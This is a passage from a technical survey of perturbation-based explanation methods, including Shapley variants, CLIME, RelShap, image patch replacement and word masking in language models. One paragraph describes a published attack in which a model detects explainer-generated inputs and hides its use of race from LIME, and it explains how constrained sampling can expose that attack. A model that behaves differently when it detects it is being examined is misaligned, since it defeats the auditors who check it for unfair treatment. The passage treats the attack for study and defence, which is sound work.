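v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) given that (x_S, X_R) lies in Z].

The region Z can be the part of the input space where the estimated density of the data is high enough. The simplest implementation draws replacement values and discards the completed row if it lies outside Z. Seminar slides from appliedAI describe the aims as attributions that don't depend on the model's behaviour away from the data, and causally accurate explanations. The method achieves the first aim by construction, as long as Z stays within the data support.

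How close the result is to marginal or conditional values depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Take the earlier 100 records in which the two columns mostly agree, with 45 each at (0,0) and (1,1) and 5 each at (0,1) and (1,0). For f = 10·x1 and the input (1,1), the attributions are:

| Method | Attributions (x1, x2) |
|---|---|
| Marginal | (5, 0) |
| Conditional | (3, 2) |
| ManifoldShap, if Z needs at least 4% of the records in a cell | (5, 0) |
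| ManifoldShap, if Z needs at least 6% | (2.5, 2.5) |

With the lower threshold, all four combinations belong to Z and nothing changes. With the higher one, ManifoldShap treats the ten records that disagree as impossible, and the unused column gets half the credit. A small error in the estimated density has the same effect if it moves a combination across the threshold. Making Z too large brings back off-support outputs, while making it too small excludes real cases.

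Instead of using a sharp boundary, an analyst can give each query less weight the more unusual an outlier detector rates its row. The effect depends on where the weight enters the calculation. In the earlier example of model k and the columns that always agree, the impossible rows can get a weight of s and the others a weight of 1. If the weights apply inside the average that defines a marginal Shapley value, the attributions for (1,1) move from (15, −10) at s = 1 to (4.8, 0.2) at s = 0.1 and approach (2.5, 2.5) as s goes to zero.

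LIME, by contrast, gives coefficients of (30, −20) for every s above zero if it draws the four masks equally often and applies no other weights and no penalty. Only the impossible rows distinguish the two columns, so they determine the split between them, however small their weight. With a ridge penalty and a very small s, the penalty determines the split instead, and the coefficients approach (5, 5). Down-weighting unrealistic inputs therefore doesn't reliably remove their influence from a regression.

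### Perturbing at right angles to the data

In *EMaP*, Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) take almost the opposite approach from conditional draws. They assume the data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and add small amounts of noise at right angles to the surface.

Their reason is that noise along the surface can distort the shape of the data more. If two records are one unit apart and each moves 0.1 along the line between them, the distance between them can change by 0.2. If each moves 0.1 at right angles to that line, the distance can grow by at most about 0.02, to √1.04. Vu and colleagues prove that, for small enough noise, the worst case along the surface distorts the distances at least as much as any perturbation at right angles to it. The theorem is about worst cases, but in simulations on five synthetic and five real datasets, noise at right angles also preserved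 the shape better on average.

A model's outputs along the surface may also be too similar to separate the effects of the features. If the data lie on a line, many different decision boundaries cross it at the same point, and querying the model on the line can't distinguish them. In the two-column example, a step at right angles to the data raises one column and lowers the other, which separates 10·x1 from 10·x2. But no data can check these outputs either, however small the steps, so the method explains how the program responds to its inputs, not how it treats real cases.

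The algorithm, called EMaP, works in five steps:

1. Learn a map from the data to two or three dimensions with UMAP, a standard method for this.
2. Pick the explained input and some training records from each class as starting points.
3. Fit a flat local approximation of the surface at each starting point.
4. Draw random noise, subtract the part that lies along the approximation and add the rest to the starting point.
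5. Fit LIME's linear model to the outputs, with weights based on distances in the low-dimensional map.

If the local approximation is tilted, the noise is no longer at right angles to the data. If the map distorts distances, the regression weights the queries incorrectly. Vu and colleagues bound the error of the local approximation, assuming that all the data lie in one flat subspace, but the bound allows an error as large as the perturbation. They say the method's main limitation is that it needs an accurate low-dimensional representation.

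In tests on review texts, using classifiers whose relevant words were known, the method found those words more accurately than LIME. On two sets of small images, its explanations matched the models' behaviour better than LIME's on most measures, though it showed no gain on one measure for handwritten digits. After about four minutes of preparation, the method took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to explain a digit with 1,000 queries, compared with 0.8 seconds for LIME.

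*EMaP* attributes the improvement over LIME to its perturbations and distances together. But for the digits, the direction of the noise can hardly have mattered. Each image has 784 pixels and the local approximation has only two or three dimensions, so if the noise is equally strong in every pixel, removing the part along the approximation reduces the noise's squared length by less than half a percent. The additional starting points and the new distances are more likely explanations for the gain.

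## Restricting perturbations to observed records, declared rules or groups of features

Users cannot easily see errors in an estimated conditional distribution. Mase and colleagues object that a neural network trained to supply plausible replacement values is another black box, and they prefer restrictions that people can inspect. An analyst can average over observed records, write rules for which inputs are possible, or switch related features on and off together.

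### Cohort Shapley: averages over real records

Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues introduced for this purpose, never builds a new input. The analyst first sets a similarity rule for each feature, which separates the records that resemble the target (the record being explained) from those that don't. For a yes-or-no feature, similar usually means equal. For age it might mean within five years. The cohort C(S) contains every record that resembles the target on all the features in S, and the value function is the cohort's average prediction:

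v(S) = (1/|C(S)|)·Σ f(x_i), summed over the records i in C(S).

If S is empty, the cohort is the whole dataset. Each added feature narrows the cohort, and the Shapley formula attributes the resulting changes in the average to that feature.

Suppose a bank has a predicted probability of repayment for each of six applicants. An analyst explains the prediction for applicant 1 using two features, high income and low debt.

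| Applicant | High income | Low debt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The four cohorts are:

| Features that must match | Applicants in the cohort | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 0.433 |
| Income | 1, 2, 3 | 0.700 |
| Debt | 1, 2, 4 | 0.633 |
| Both | 1, 2 | 0.800 |

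Income adds 0.267 if it comes first and 0.167 if it comes second, so its value is about 0.217. Debt adds 0.200 or 0.100, so its value is 0.150. Together they account for 0.367, the gap between the matching cohort's average of 0.800 and the overall average of 0.433. The target's prediction is 0.9, which is 0.467 above the overall average. The remaining 0.1 is the gap between her prediction and her cohort's average. Neither feature can explain it, because applicant 2 matches her on both. The model may use their exact incomes, or a column that the analyst left out.

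Changing the similarity rule changes the result. Suppose "high income" means more than 40,000, applicant 2 earns 45,000, and applicants 1 and 3 earn more than 50,000. If the analyst raises the threshold to 50,000, applicant 2 no longer matches the target on income. The income cohort then contains applicants 1 and 3 and still averages 0.700, but the target is alone in the cohort that matches on both features. The values become 0.267 and 0.200, which add up to the full 0.467. The fit is better, but the last average now comes from a single prediction.

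Because cohort Shapley uses predictions only for real records, a model's outputs on impossible inputs can't affect its attributions. It gives the models f, h and k from the two-column example the same attributions, (2.5, 2.5). Mase and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features and a model that returns 1 only for the input (1,1,0). If all eight inputs are equally common, the values for the target (0,0,0) are −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. If (1,1,0) never occurs, all three values are zero.

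The same change to the data is less welcome for the model x1 − 2·x2, because it gives credit to x3, which the model ignores. With all eight inputs present, x3 gets zero. Without (1,1,0), the features are slightly dependent and x3 gets 2/63, or about 0.03. Like conditional Shapley values, cohort Shapley can therefore give credit to features the model doesn't use, which is a disputed property.

Cohort Shapley requires only a table of stored predictions, so the analyst doesn't need to run the model. The same calculation works for actual outcomes or for the model's errors. Of the eight methods that Mase and colleagues compare, only cohort Shapley works without access to the model.

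The main drawback is that, with many features or narrow similarity rules, the cohort soon contains only the target. Mase and colleagues accept that some averages then rest on very few predictions, but consider these averages much more reliable than extreme extrapolations. If no other record matches the target on any feature, however, every feature gets the same value, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's objection to matching records. Wider similarity rules delay this problem but leave more of the target's own prediction unexplained.

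### An application to criminal risk scores

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of reoffending. The company keeps its formula secret, so outside researchers can't query it with altered inputs. In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) used stored COMPAS ratings of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. They coded ratings of 5 or more as 1, a prediction of reoffending, and lower ratings as 0.

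The features were race, gender, age in three bands, prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. These allow only 120 combinations, with about 44 defendants per combination on average, which makes the dataset unusually well suited to the method.

Race was not an input to COMPAS, yet its cohort Shapley value was positive for every Black defendant (0.067 on average) and negative for every White defendant (−0.101 on average). So in some cohorts, race carries information about the rating beyond what the other recorded features convey. The values do not show how that information gets into the rating, since COMPAS used more features than the dataset contains.

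In their later paper, Mase and colleagues also explained the prediction errors, meaning the actual outcome (1 for a new arrest within two years) minus the prediction. The average value for race was −0.036 for Black defendants, who reoffended less often than predicted, and 0.054 for White defendants, who reoffended more often. These values nearly match the two groups' average errors, −0.035 and 0.054, so the method added almost nothing to a simple comparison of the groups. It is more useful for individuals because it gives each defendant a separate value for race.

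To measure uncertainty, they reweighted the defendants at random 1,000 times and found that both group averages differed significantly from zero. The reweighting accounts for chance in which defendants entered the data, but not for the choice of age and arrest bands. They also warn that the dataset is probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS.

### LIME with declared rules

An analyst who can query the model may prefer to construct new inputs but rule out impossible ones. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (2022), added this option to LIME. Their tool, CLIME, works as follows:

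1. The user writes a formula with "and", "or" and "not" that states which masks are allowed.
2. A sampler draws masks that satisfy the formula, all with equal or nearly equal probability.
3. CLIME turns the masks into inputs and queries the model, as LIME does.
4. It fits a linear surrogate with a limited number of features.

Drawing masks at random and discarding the forbidden ones can be very slow. If LIME keeps each of 30 features with probability one half, only about one mask in 2.3 million changes at most two of them. CLIME instead generates allowed masks directly, using software from formal logic. The formula that expresses the rules can refer only to the units that LIME switches on and off, so a rule about exact ages and years in a job must first become a rule about bins.

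Shrotri and colleagues tested CLIME on a bank's records of calls to sell a savings product, using rules that Deutch and Frost had proposed in 2019. Under one set of rules, a client has no previous contacts exactly when the time since the last contact is undefined, and exactly when the outcome of the last campaign is unknown. Another requires students to be unmarried and under 35.

For one client, ordinary LIME listed all three contact columns among its top five features. With the rules, only the time since the last contact remained. If this client had never been contacted, that choice was arbitrary, because keeping any of the three values forces the other two to stay. The rank condition then fails, and the queries determine only the sum of the three coefficients.

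CLIME also reports fidelity, the share of allowed masks for which the surrogate and the model predict the same class. Shrotri and colleagues averaged it over 100 clients and ten random forests:

| Allowed inputs | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| All | 0.90 |
| Those that obey the data rules | 0.89 |
| Those that obey the data rules and describe clients with no previous contact | 0.98 |

Removing impossible inputs did not improve fidelity, which rose only when the user narrowed the question to one group of clients. Shrotri and colleagues recommend refining the rules until fidelity is high, but a rule can also raise fidelity by making the task trivial. If the model refuses nearly everyone in a small region, a surrogate that always predicts refusal has high fidelity but explains nothing. Their algorithm can guarantee that the fidelity estimate is close to the true value for the chosen region,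 but it doesn't help the user decide whether that region is sensible.

Rules can also expose a model designed to deceive an explainer. Slack and co-authors published an attack in 2020 that uses a detector to check whether an input looks real. The model bases its prediction on race if the input looks real and on an irrelevant feature otherwise. LIME's perturbed rows usually differ from the original in many features, so the detector recognises them as artificial.

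To explain a prediction about a person, Shrotri and colleagues allowed only inputs that differed in at most h features from each of that person's three nearest neighbours in the data. With h = 2, race was the top feature in 60% of 200 explanations. With h of 5 or more, the irrelevant feature almost always came first, as it did in every ordinary LIME explanation. For a model not designed to fool explanations, the top features hardly changed with h. A change in the top features as h varies is therefore a warning sign, although they concede that a more sophisticated attack might avoid it.

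### RelShap: rules taken from a database

RelShap finds many of its rules automatically. Lee and colleagues note that companies usually combine several database tables into one before they train a model. The database may specify, for example, that a customer number determines a date of birth, but the combined table doesn't record this rule. RelShap recovers such rules from the database's design, from the query that combined the tables and from the data. It treats column A as determining column B if no value of A occurs with two different values of B.

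In the earlier loan example, age determines life stage. Suppose the coalition keeps only the applicant's age of 35, and the background record describes an unemployed 63-year-old. KernelSHAP copies the life stage "older" from that record. RelShap sets life stage to "middle" and copies only the employment status and total spending.

Discarding invalid rows, as the simplest version of ManifoldShap does, would leave no queries containing an unemployed person, because only two of the six applicants listed are middle-aged and neither is unemployed. RelShap corrects the life stage instead, so half of its queries contain an unemployed person. Both approaches satisfy the rule that age determines life stage, but the average output can differ.

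RelShap also has an optional mode that traces values back to the original tables. Only one applicant is 35, so keeping the age identifies him, and RelShap restores his employment status and spending as well. The query is then his own record, and if age comes first in the ordering, it receives the whole difference from the average. A correct rule can therefore cause the same thin-cohort problem.

Lee and colleagues tested their method, RelShap, on an artificial model that returned 1 for anyone over 50 and added a penalty of adjustable size whenever life stage contradicted age. No real record triggered the penalty. Life stage contradicted age in 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions, 5.1% of ManifoldShap's, 4.8% of those from an estimated conditional distribution and none of RelShap's. As the penalty grew, KernelSHAP increasingly ranked life stage first, but RelShap always ranked age first.

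The test confirms that RelShap enforces its rules, but Lee and colleagues built the model to misbehave exactly where those rules apply. A model with an unknown fault elsewhere would be a harder test. On datasets without built-in ground truth, they found that the explanations often changed substantially, but this alone is not evidence that the explanations improved.

Such rules can also reduce computation. If a determines b, the coalitions {a} and {a, b} have the same value, as do {a, c} and {a, b, c}. With three features, RelShap therefore needs to evaluate only six of the eight coalitions, and the Shapley values don't change.

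### Logic-based explanations and small samples

A logic-based explanation lists input values that are enough to guarantee the model's decision, rather than giving each feature a number. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) presents a way to compute lists that are guaranteed to be as short as possible, or at least to contain no unnecessary values. The method needs a logical description of the model, so it doesn't work for a true black box.

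Under a declared rule, the list has to guarantee the decision only for inputs that satisfy the rule. Suppose the bank approves anyone for whom f = 10·x1 is at least 5. For the input (1,1), x1 = 1 guarantees approval whatever x2 is, but x2 = 1 does not, because f(0,1) = 0. If a rule states that the two columns always agree, x2 = 1 also guarantees approval, although f does not depend on x2. Stricter rules can therefore shorten explanations by letting one column stand in for another.

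Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, point out that an absolute guarantee often requires a long list. They give up certainty and look for at most k values that make the model's average output as high as possible, using the conditional value function. If T is the approval threshold, U the highest output that is possible with those values fixed, and v(S) the average, then the probability of the same decision is at least

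(v(S) − T) / (U − T).

With a threshold of 0.5, a maximum of 1 and an average of 0.9, the chance of approval is at least 80%. The method needs a model of the data distribution, so it has the same estimation problems as the learned samplers. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) similarly limits the number of features and minimises the chance of a wrong prediction, but its constraints apply to the search for an explanation, not to the inputs.

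An explainer could instead check a list only against observed records. For m records and n features, this takes at most m·n comparisons. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study what such an explainer can promise. Four of their ten axioms are:

- Feasibility: an explanation contains only values from the record being explained.
- Success: every record has at least one explanation.
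- Irreducibility: if any value is dropped, some observed record with a different decision fits the explanation.
- Coherence: explanations for two different decisions never fit the same possible input.

They prove that no explainer can satisfy all four. Four records are enough to show why:

| Housing | Job | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Teacher | Approved |
| Tenant | Nurse | Approved |
| Tenant | Driver | Refused |
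| Owner | Nurse | Refused |

The only irreducible explanation for the first approval is "teacher", because another tenant was refused. The only one for the last refusal is "owner", because another nurse was approved. A teacher who owns a home would fit both explanations, so the bank would have to both approve and refuse the same person. The sample contains no such applicant, and the model's decision for one is unknown.

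Each solution has a drawback. One of Amgoud and colleagues' explainers keeps only explanations that don't conflict with any other valid explanation. They tried it on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. In the data, "gives milk" is enough to identify every mammal and "has feathers" is enough to identify every bird, but these explanations conflict because an imaginary animal could have both features. To avoid the conflict, one explanation for why an antelope is a mammal needed 14 of the 16 features.

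Amgoud and colleagues also propose fitting a decision tree that matches the model on every observed record and explaining the tree instead. If the tree splits on milk first, "gives milk" remains a complete explanation for a mammal, while every explanation for a bird must include "gives no milk". The conflict disappears because the tree classifies feathered animals that give milk as mammals. They acknowledge that the choice of tree is essentially arbitrary, so its explanations may not hold for the original model across all inputs.

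### Switching features in groups

Analysts can avoid many impossible combinations without listing rules by perturbing related features together. If age and years in the job always come from the same person, a 23-year-old never gets someone else's thirty years of employment. The group then receives one attribution. Putting twelve features into four groups of three reduces the number of coalitions from 4,096 to 16. Unrealistic inputs can still occur when features in different groups are related.

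A single attribution for a group hides the effects of the individual features. With the reference (0,0), the two home-ownership columns together get 10 points whether the program is f, h or k. A reader can't tell from this number which column the program reads, or that k returns 50 when the columns disagree. Effects within a group can also cancel. Suppose that, compared with the reference, an applicant's age lowers the score by 8 points and their years in the job raise it by 8. The group gets zero, but an applicant of the same age with fewer years in the job would score lower.

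The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1977, gives each feature its own number while respecting the groups. It averages a feature's contribution over those orders in which the members of each group stay next to one another. The earlier example with a duplicate column shows the effect. The model gives 24 points for having both a steady job and a home, and two columns record the home. With conditional removal, the attributions are:

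| Grouping | Job | Home (bank) | Home (agency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| The two home columns together | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Job with the bank's column | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

All three rows use the same model and data. Grouping the two home columns restores the 9 points that job had before somebody added the duplicate. In the last row, a poor grouping gives the two home columns different credit even though they carry identical information.

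Owen values reintroduce some impossible inputs, because dividing credit between two members of a group requires evaluating one without the other. If the bank's and the agency's columns form the only group, the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value, and model k's attributions with the reference (0,0) are again (30, −20). An explanation can avoid these inputs only by switching all the features in the group together.

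Groups can also contain smaller groups, in which case the method divides credit among the largest groups first, then within each one until it reaches single features. SHAP's partition explainer does this with a tree of features. A different tree can give different attributions, so a user has to justify the tree as well as the replacement rule.

Other methods replace the groups with a graph that links related features. The Myerson value, another division rule from 1977, counts only the joint effects of features that are connected within the coalition. Suppose a model gives 12 points if an applicant's January and March balances are both high, and ignores February. If all three balances are high for the applicant and low for the reference, the ordinary Shapley values are 6 for January, 0 for February and 6 for March.

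If the graph links only neighbouring months, January and March are not connected without February. The Myerson value therefore gives 4 points to each month, including February, which the model ignores. L-Shapley, a faster approximation, evaluates each feature only together with its neighbours. If the neighbourhood extends one month in each direction, L-Shapley never includes both January and March when scoring either of them, so neither appears to add anything. February's neighbourhood includes both, but February itself adds nothing, so all three months get zero. Using a graph to simplify the calculation is safe only if the model doesn't combine features that are far apart in the graph.

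### Who sets the rules, and what happens when they are wrong

Cohort Shapley requires a person to decide which records are similar. Mase and colleagues consider this both a burden and a safeguard, because they doubt that people would accept an automatic verdict on whether a system is fair without seeing which cases were treated as similar. In CLIME the user writes the rules, while RelShap proposes rules for the user to inspect.

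Automatic discovery can produce rules that hold only by coincidence. Among the six applicants that Lee and colleagues list, age also determines employment status, because the only two people of the same age are both unemployed. Total spending determines every other column, because no two applicants spent the same amount. Neither rule would hold with more data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that false rules found in small datasets would carry over into the explanations.

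Rules that people declare can also be wrong. The bank rule that students are unmarried and under 35 excludes a married student of 40, who could easily apply. An explainer that follows this rule will never query the model about such a client when explaining another client's prediction, even if the model treats such clients badly. If she asks for an explanation herself, her own record breaks the rule. Rules can also be too loose and admit inputs that nobody will ever submit.

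The choice of restriction matters most when the organisation being examined makes it. A bank could declare that its own records and the credit agency's always agree, which would keep k's 50 points out of every explanation. It could also treat ethnic group and neighbourhood as one feature and report a single number for both. An outside auditor can ask for the rules and groups, repeat the analysis without them and query the model on the excluded inputs.

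One way to check a rule is to count the real records that break it. If there are any, the rule is too strict, unless those records contain errors. If there are none, the rule may still be wrong. In the two-column data, nobody has a yes from the bank and a no from the agency, which could mean that such an applicant is impossible or just that none has applied yet.

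## Images, text and language models

Rules about which inputs are possible suit tables, where each column has a fixed meaning. Nobody can list which pixels may sit side by side or which words may follow one another, so methods for images and text depend heavily on the rule for replacing what they remove. A missing image region or word has no neutral replacement, that is, one that carries no evidence for or against any output.

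Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, cannot accept an image with missing pixels. The network slides small filters across a complete grid, so every missing pixel must be given some colour. Suppose one filter measures the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Over an even sky with a brightness of 0.8, its output is 0. If an analyst paints part of the sky black, the output along the edge of the patch rises to 0.8, and the image now contains a sharp outline. Mid-grey, with a brightness of 0.5, reduces that output to 0.3. Using the sky's own colour removes the outline, but the patch still looks like sky.

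An analyst can delete a word outright, but the remaining words then form a different sentence. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves praise.

### Grey patches, blur and generated content

In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the change in the class score at each position. According to *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Ancona and co-authors later showed that the focus of the resulting heatmap can shift with the size of the square. Blurring a region instead avoids most of the hard outline but preserves large shapes. Prediction Difference Analysis (2017) replaces the region either with a patch from the same position in another image, a marginal draw, or with values sampled to resemble the surroundings, a rough conditional draw.

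FIDO (Chang et al., 2019) uses the in-painting described earlier to replace parts of an image. It searches for a small region whose replacement lowers the class score, or for a small region that is enough to preserve the score. In-painting avoids leaving a grey square in the image, but the generator may restore the feature that the analyst wanted to remove. For example, it may fill in a dog's covered ear with another ear, because that is the most plausible content for the gap.

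Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with the ear and 0.3 without it. If the generator paints an ear 80% of the time, the average output after removal is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

so the ear's attribution is 0.12 instead of 0.6. With a perfect generator and an ear that the rest of the dog fully implies, it would be zero. The same thing happens in the two-column example. When an analyst removes only x1 and fills it in from x2, the output of 10·x1 stays at 10, so the remove-one-feature summary gives both columns zero. Shapley values give each column 2.5 because some of their coalitions lack both. A method for images likewise has to hide enough of the dog at once that the surroundings no longer imply the rest.

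The low number correctly measures what the ear adds to the visible parts of the dog, but it is misleading as a guide to which pixels the classifier uses. The same problem affects attempts to use the model's output to rank replacement rules by how natural their results are. Bluecher and co-authors (2024) proposed a score based on the model's confidence in the original class after part of the image is replaced. An unnatural patch tends to lower that confidence, but a generator that repaints the dog keeps it high, so a good score can mean either that the fill-in is harmless or that it removed no evidence of the dog.

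### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues tested how strongly stand-ins cause missingness bias, the systematic shift in predictions mentioned earlier. They removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and compared two classifiers. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. ViT-S, a vision transformer, converts each patch into a unit called a token and can process any number of tokens, so for this model they dropped the tokens of the missing patches.

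When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original class. The transformer usually kept its prediction or chose a related class.

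The bias also affected LIME's explanations. Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists. For the transformer with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because there was no colour to vary. The transformer's predictions stayed sensible when tokens were dropped, which is better evidence for dropping them.

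Training can also reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, its predictions changed much less when patches were removed. But the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original one.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same technique to find misleading cues in images, and states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias at all. Jain and colleagues say in some places that discarding tokens eliminates the bias and in others that it substantially reduces it. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because an ordinary vision transformer trains on complete images, so a partial set of tokens is still unusual. The remaining tokens also carry their positions, which may still reveal the outline of a missing object. An analyst who can only submit image files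 can't use the technique, because it requires control over how the model processes its input.

### Five replacement rules for flood images

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Anastasia Schlegel and Ronny Hänsch tested how much the choice of perturbation matters for a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. Calm water looks dark in these images because it reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite, so any value used to replace pixels has a physical meaning. They used about 450 images of 512 × 512 pixels from eleven floods.

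For each patch, they replaced the pixels and measured how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction. They compared five replacements:

- the lowest value in the image channel;
- the average value of the background, meaning everything that isn't water;
- a single random value that fits the patch's surroundings;
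- a patch from another image;
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

They also tried patches of 8, 32 and 128 pixels a side, as well as superpixels. A 128-pixel patch covers one sixteenth of the image and gets a much higher score than an 8-pixel patch, but it can contain both water and land, and a single score cannot separate their effects. The 8-pixel patches show narrow rivers more precisely but need many more queries, because covering an image without overlap takes 4,096 of them, compared with 16 of the largest patches.

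To compare the replacements, Schlegel and Hänsch plotted each pixel's score against its distance from the water's edge. They also removed regions in order of their scores and tracked how well the network's output still matched the true water area, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers and large stretches of water, three of the replacements gave these results with 32-pixel patches:

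| Replacement | Score of water | Score of background | Match with the true water area during removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | Mostly positive | Mostly positive, and higher | Fell sharply only after about 70% of the regions |
| Background average | Positive | Negative | Fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% |
| Shuffled pixels | Negative | Positive | Fell only slightly until removal reached the water |

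The network and the images are the same in every row, but two of the replacements give opposite signs to both classes. Shuffling keeps the brightness of a stretch of water and destroys only its arrangement, so it mainly tests whether the network relies on continuous edges. The background average turns water into something like land, while the lowest value makes patches of land so dark that they look like water. With the lowest value, the background therefore seems important, although the network's output hardly gets worse until removal reaches the real water.

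The other two replacements gave maps similar to those for the background average. Most of the pixels in the data are background, so a random value or a patch from elsewhere is usually background too. Drawing replacements from data therefore doesn't avoid choosing a reference, since the most common class becomes the reference.

No replacement was best everywhere. The area under the removal curve, which is lower when the match falls early, was typically above 0.7 when the replacement was the lowest value. When pixels were shuffled instead, it was near 0.7 in the two groups with the most water and near 0.3 in the other three. Schlegel and Hänsch caution that shuffling may score well for the wrong reason, because it breaks up small patches of water and so ranks them highly. The removal test also needed its own replacement. The network treated random noise as water, so they replaced water with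 the image's average background and background with its average water, which may favour maps based on the background average. After they excluded cloudy images, only 44 remained for this test, an average of about nine per group.

### Removing words from text

Text offers more ways to remove something. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five:

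| Method | What the model receives in place of the word |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing; the text becomes shorter |
| Mask token | A special symbol for a hidden word |
| Zero vector | Zeros instead of the word's numerical representation |
| Attention mask | The word stays in its position, but the model's other positions cannot read it |
| Infilling | Words proposed by a language model, with the outputs averaged over several proposals |

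Another common choice is padding, a symbol that brings short texts up to the length of longer ones. An attention mask normally makes the model ignore padding, but if an analyst inserts it without the mask, the model has to process it.

Hase and colleagues trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models suited to classification, from ten random seeds each. The two tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy, reasoning that a model is less accurate on less familiar inputs.

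The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it is the only one of the five that produces ordinary sentences.

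The infilling result shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure. A language model that has to fill in most of a film review can easily write a fluent review with the opposite verdict. The classifier then disagrees with the original label because the meaning has changed, not because the text is unfamiliar. The other four methods add no false evidence of this kind, so accuracy is a fairer way to compare them with one another.

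### How training accidents enter an explanation

Researchers already knew that when an input is unfamiliar to a model, it is hard to tell whether performance falls because information is missing or because the input looks odd. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak for a single trained model. They argue that replacing a word did cause the output to fall, and that a model familiar with the altered input would be a different model. They object instead that people take an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, while the output at inputs unlike anything in the data also depends on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and technical settings.

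Their example is a version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves just the mask token, so every attribution has the form

attribution of the word = f(word) − f(mask token).

The mask token never occurs in the training data for this task, so the data don't determine f(mask token). Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. The word's attribution is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, even though both models score the word the same. This is the simplest form of the general extrapolation problem, and it arises even without correlated features.

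Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed and its label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared, though the researchers left out infilling because it would have required too much computation during training. They acknowledge that random seeds may still have some influence. Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

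### Does a mask token avoid unfamiliar inputs?

BERT's original training at least included mask tokens, which hid the words it learned to predict. Most current large language models learn to predict the next word instead and have no mask token. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless state in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that replacing a word with a mask token introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts.

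Their experimental details don't support this. For the 50 open models they tested, the "mask token" is whatever special symbol was available. Llama 2 and Mistral get the symbol for an unknown word, Llama 3 gets a reserved symbol, and most Qwen models get the symbol that marks the end of a text. Two sizes of Qwen3 get a symbol for padding images. None of these normally stands in for a word in the middle of a question. An end-of-text symbol there might suggest that an unrelated document is starting.

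Qin and colleagues use the masked inputs to measure interactions, which are effects that arise only when several words occur together. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the interaction is

I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds of the correct output when only the listed words remain. All four terms come from sentences in which at least three of the five words are masked. Qin and colleagues prove that the interactions add up to the model's output for every possible mask. That result would hold for any stand-in, however strange, so it doesn't support this one.

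Qin and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", altered the interactions. When the model's answer changed, about half the important interactions reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two. They regard this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, but the model may simply be less stable on heavily masked questions than on intact ones.

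The choice of symbol also complicates their comparison of model sizes. In the Qwen3 series, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models have a different replacement symbol from the 4- and 32-billion-parameter models, so any difference between the two pairs could reflect the symbol as well as the size.

### Scoring a generated answer

Unlike a classifier, which returns a number, a language model returns text that can vary even when the prompt stays the same. To find which part of a prompt led to an answer, an analyst therefore has to turn answers into numbers. The most common way is to keep the original answer fixed, change the prompt, and compute the answer's new probability under the model. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

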